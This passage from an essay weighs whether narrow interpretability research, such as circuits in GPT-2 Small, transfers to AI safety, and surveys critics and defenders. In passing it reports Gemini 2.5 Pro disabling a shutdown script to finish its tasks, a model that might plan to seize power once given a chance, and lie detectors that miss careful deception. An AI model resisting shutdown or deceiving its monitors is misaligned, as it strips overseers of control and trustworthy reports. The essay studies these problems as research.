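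The story is a better argument for doing science than for expecting that science to lead to safety. Bau treats the detection of deception as a separate line of research with its own motives, and doesn't promise that studying how models represent facts will help with it. A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he hoped to settle a dispute about whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and revised the text. Galileo's question was very important before he had an answer, and it is harder to say the same of the question of how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names.

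Others put more weight on how hard it is to predict which research will matter. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists fields that people once considered irrelevant, including neural networks and, before modern encryption, number theory. A comment on Google DeepMind's essay similarly argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. These examples show that research that looks useless can later become important. They can't show how likely that is, because nobody keeps a list of the obscure fields that stayed obscure.

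They also can't show that a payoff will help safety. The discovery of induction heads influenced practical work fairly soon, but that work was the design of more capable models. Potts says the discovery led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers, and Orgad and colleagues say it directly influenced one of them, Mamba. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, had warned that successful interpretability could speed up AI progress. A late payoff of this kind could count against the research on safety grounds.

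Narrow results may also take too long to reach safety tools. At the pace of the basic research in Project Hindsight, the 2021 work on induction heads would reach a safety tool in about 2030, or after 2040 if it resembled the slower undirected research. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose models within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. But he also warned that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He proposed using export controls on chips to gain a lead of a year or two, part of which could be used to make interpretability more reliable.

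Google DeepMind wants its work to pay off within about ten years, which is compatible with Amodei's bet. The team gives particular weight to the next two to five years, because it thinks powerful AI might arrive that soon. It would prefer quick feedback even if powerful AI were 20 years away, because it thinks long projects succeed through a series of shorter steps that researchers can check.

AI systems that do interpretability research could speed it up. Olah has suggested that the field may need such automation, and Google DeepMind reports that agents already carry out some investigations. A circuit that takes a person months to find might take a machine an afternoon. That would make ambitious research more feasible but reduce the value of finding circuits by hand now, since a machine could repeat the work later. Good tests of whether an explanation is correct would become more valuable,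 because nobody could check thousands of machine-written explanations one by one.

Automating interpretability research would not necessarily win the race Amodei describes, because AI that can do this research can probably do other AI research too. Segerie thinks a system that could rewrite a large model as readable code would be too dangerous to build, since people or machines could use the code to improve the model. More automated effort also can't extract information that a tool doesn't provide, as Karvonen and colleagues found when Claude Fable 5 tried to get more out of their tool. Their result doesn't suggest that interpretability is close to Anthropic's 2025 goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

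### The case against transfer

The opposing argument has four premises:

1. Researchers choose narrow tasks because they are easy to analyse, so the results reveal little about dangerous behaviour.
2. Explanations cover typical cases, while the risk lies in exceptions.
3. Years of work have produced few tools that do better than simpler methods.
4. The same people and money could do more for safety elsewhere.

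Critics conclude that the field should do much less interpretability research on narrow tasks. Some reject nearly all detailed reverse engineering, while others object only to how much of the field's effort it takes up.

#### Easy tasks

Segerie writes that researchers studied induction heads because they were easy to study, and doesn't see how the two-names circuit could help anyone detect deception. Even within its task, the circuit explains why GPT-2 Small ranks "Mary" above "John" but not why those two names are candidates at all. The properties that make a model dangerous, such as sycophancy or an ability to hack, are broad and involve many parts working together. A feature that responds to pictures of guns doesn't make a model dangerous, since a system for spotting weapons would need one too.

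Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) extend this point in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* by citing Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton said that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. People use neural networks for problems that no one can write simple rules for. Tasks that a simple algorithm can solve may therefore give a misleading idea of what most of a network is like.

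Defenders of narrow tasks reply that a simple task makes it possible to tell a correct explanation from a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues accept simplified tasks as controlled tests but warn that the insights may not transfer. The defense works well for methods, since a method that fails on shuffled cards is unlikely to succeed on deception. It works less well for findings, because an accurate account of how a model handles shuffling doesn't by itself explain how it handles other tasks. Google DeepMind doesn't rule out toy models or GPT-2 Small, but expects anyone who uses them to show a convincing link to a safety goal.

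#### Typical cases and exceptions

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that people can't compress a model that fills terabytes into a paragraph without losing its handling of unusual cases, and unusual cases are often where systems become dangerous. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* contains a more exact version of this argument. Researchers can score an explanation by substituting it for the model's own computation and measuring how well the result predicts text:

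share explained = (baseline loss − loss with the explanation) ÷ (baseline loss − the model's loss)

The baseline is a crude predictor, such as one that uses only word frequencies. In an invented example, the baseline has a loss of 7.0, a strong model 2.0 and an older, weaker model 2.1. An explanation of the strong model that brings the loss down to 2.1 recovers 4.9 of the 5.0 difference, so it scores 98%. But the weaker model also has a loss of 2.1, so the explanation might leave out everything the strong model does better. One participant estimated that the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about this size, and suggested that explanations of large models need to reach roughly 99%. The explanation of the copy-suppressing head scored 77% at best.

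Another participant found this compelling but doubted the 99% threshold. A stronger model may succeed in a few important cases where the weaker one fails, rather than being slightly better at everything, and researchers could study those cases directly. Substituting an explanation also disturbs the rest of the network, so part of the missing score may come from the test rather than from a gap in understanding.

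Researchers can find a problem by understanding only the part of the model that causes it, as the experiment with Sonnet 4.5 showed, but to rule one out they have to know that there is nothing important in the part they can't explain. Even a full account of what a model is doing now might not be enough. Segerie quotes the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who points out that a model may have no plan to seize power until it gets a chance, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for being in a jungle. The objection about exceptions is therefore much more damaging to Amodei's brain scan than to the use of partial findings as clues.

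#### The track record

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and list techniques that disappointed. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier, but a 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one pattern until researchers tried a different set of sentences. They also cite Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

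Most of these examples are techniques, so they are weak evidence on whether a well-tested finding can transfer. The exception is the Chinchilla study by Lieberum and colleagues, which produced an explanation that held up poorly when the question format changed. Hendrycks and Hiscott also prefer an approach they call representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. It still examines a model's internals, but it studies patterns of activity across many neurons, as work on the refusal direction does, instead of searching for circuits.

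Potts defends interpretability in general but concedes that it lacks a success story in safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the model's training and instructions. Neither step is publicly known to have involved circuit analysis. Potts still supports long-term investment in interpretability, arguing that behavioural tests will eventually fail in high-stakes situations where people try to defeat them.

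In 2023 Segerie predicted that if Google DeepMind ever discovered deception in a model, it would probably do so by ordinary prompting. A later investigation fits this prediction, although it didn't find deception. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, by contrast, changing the activations revealed something that ordinary tests had missed, though neither investigation used a circuit.

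Some narrow findings may lack uses partly because few researchers had a reason to look for any. Orgad and colleagues say that journals and conferences accept interpretability papers for new methods alone, and that reviewers may dismiss a practical application as mere engineering. But this can't be the whole explanation, because several teams that did look for uses found that simpler methods worked about as well.

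#### Other uses of the effort

Hendrycks and Hiscott would scale interpretability research down and plan on the assumption that it will fail. Segerie would put more effort into preventing deception and thinking about it conceptually. Google DeepMind claims only that the next researcher to join the field will probably do more good working on a safety problem in a modern model. It calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want that work to stop.

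That advice depends on how many people already do each kind of work, which is uncertain. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full time on pragmatic interpretability that year. Google DeepMind says it finds it hard to tell whether too many people work on ambitious reverse engineering. Its impression is that most people in the field prefer curiosity-driven basic science, but much of that work doesn't try to explain a whole network. If few people are trying to do so, moving them to other work would gain little and could end a line of research that might still succeed.

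### What carries over

A middle view is that methods, concepts and trained people transfer from narrow research, while specific circuits do not. The Google DeepMind team comes close to this view, saying that interpretability researchers have skills, tools and tastes that are useful elsewhere in safety, but that much of what the field does "doesn't transfer well". It gives experimental design as an example of a skill that transfers. Someone who has learned to rule out other explanations in activation patching can use the same care when choosing which words of a prompt to change.

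Google DeepMind also thinks that most safety contributions from interpretability are about methods. Findings about a model that differs greatly from future systems are seldom useful in themselves, but they can show which techniques work. The team applies this to the discovery of features for familiar names, in which Nanda took part. It thinks the discovery mattered more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can find things nobody was looking for than for what it revealed about hallucination.

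The evidence from safety tools mostly fits this view. Path patching helped choose which heads to train against sycophancy, and people who had studied circuits went on to build probes for Gemini. But the view is slightly too pessimistic about findings, because a general description of a mechanism sometimes transfers even when the exact components do not. Guo and colleagues applied the account of a lookup stage to three new models after finding the relevant layers again. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* suggests that findings can also give theorists concrete phenomena to explain.

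This middle position changes the foundational claim more than it supports it. Researchers originally hoped to understand one part after another and eventually put the parts together. If the main products are methods and skills, it matters little whether researchers study names, facts or shuffled cards, and starting with a task more relevant to safety, such as refusal, might have taught them just as much. Narrow tasks did have clear answers, which probably made methods like path patching easier to develop. That is a good reason to have studied some of them, but a weaker reason to study more.

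### Where the two camps stand

Nanda's views have changed considerably. An early list by Nanda gave 20 ways interpretability could help, and Segerie wrote a long reply to it in 2023. In a later interview, Nanda told 80,000 Hours about becoming "a big convert to probes", calling them simple and boring but effective. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarized Nanda as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead", because the obstacles are too great to overcome before companies deploy very powerful AI.

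The 2026 publications don't show either camp persuading the other. Orgad and colleagues, who want researchers to track practical uses, say they don't disagree with Bau. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six orientations, each with its own goals and assumptions. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay, describes the pragmatic approach as appealing but "quietly broken".

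The two camps disagree less about curiosity-driven research than they appear to. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work, told Google DeepMind that objective tasks are helpful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. His team explored freely, but in a new and powerful model where a discovery was likely to matter. Google DeepMind recommends that most researchers limit such exploration to a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that tests what they have learned.

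The camps differ more over how to measure progress. Gao would judge ambitious research by how faithfully circuits reproduce a model's behaviour and how well people can predict when features activate. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these measures, so Gao wants the field to work towards them gradually. Google DeepMind would judge the same research by whether it helps with a practical task, such as finding a hidden goal trained into a model. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, and later concluded that this had taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful.

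Practical tasks can mislead researchers too. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model openly tells itself to lie. The detector could get a perfect score on a test made of such cases but still miss a model that deceives people more carefully.
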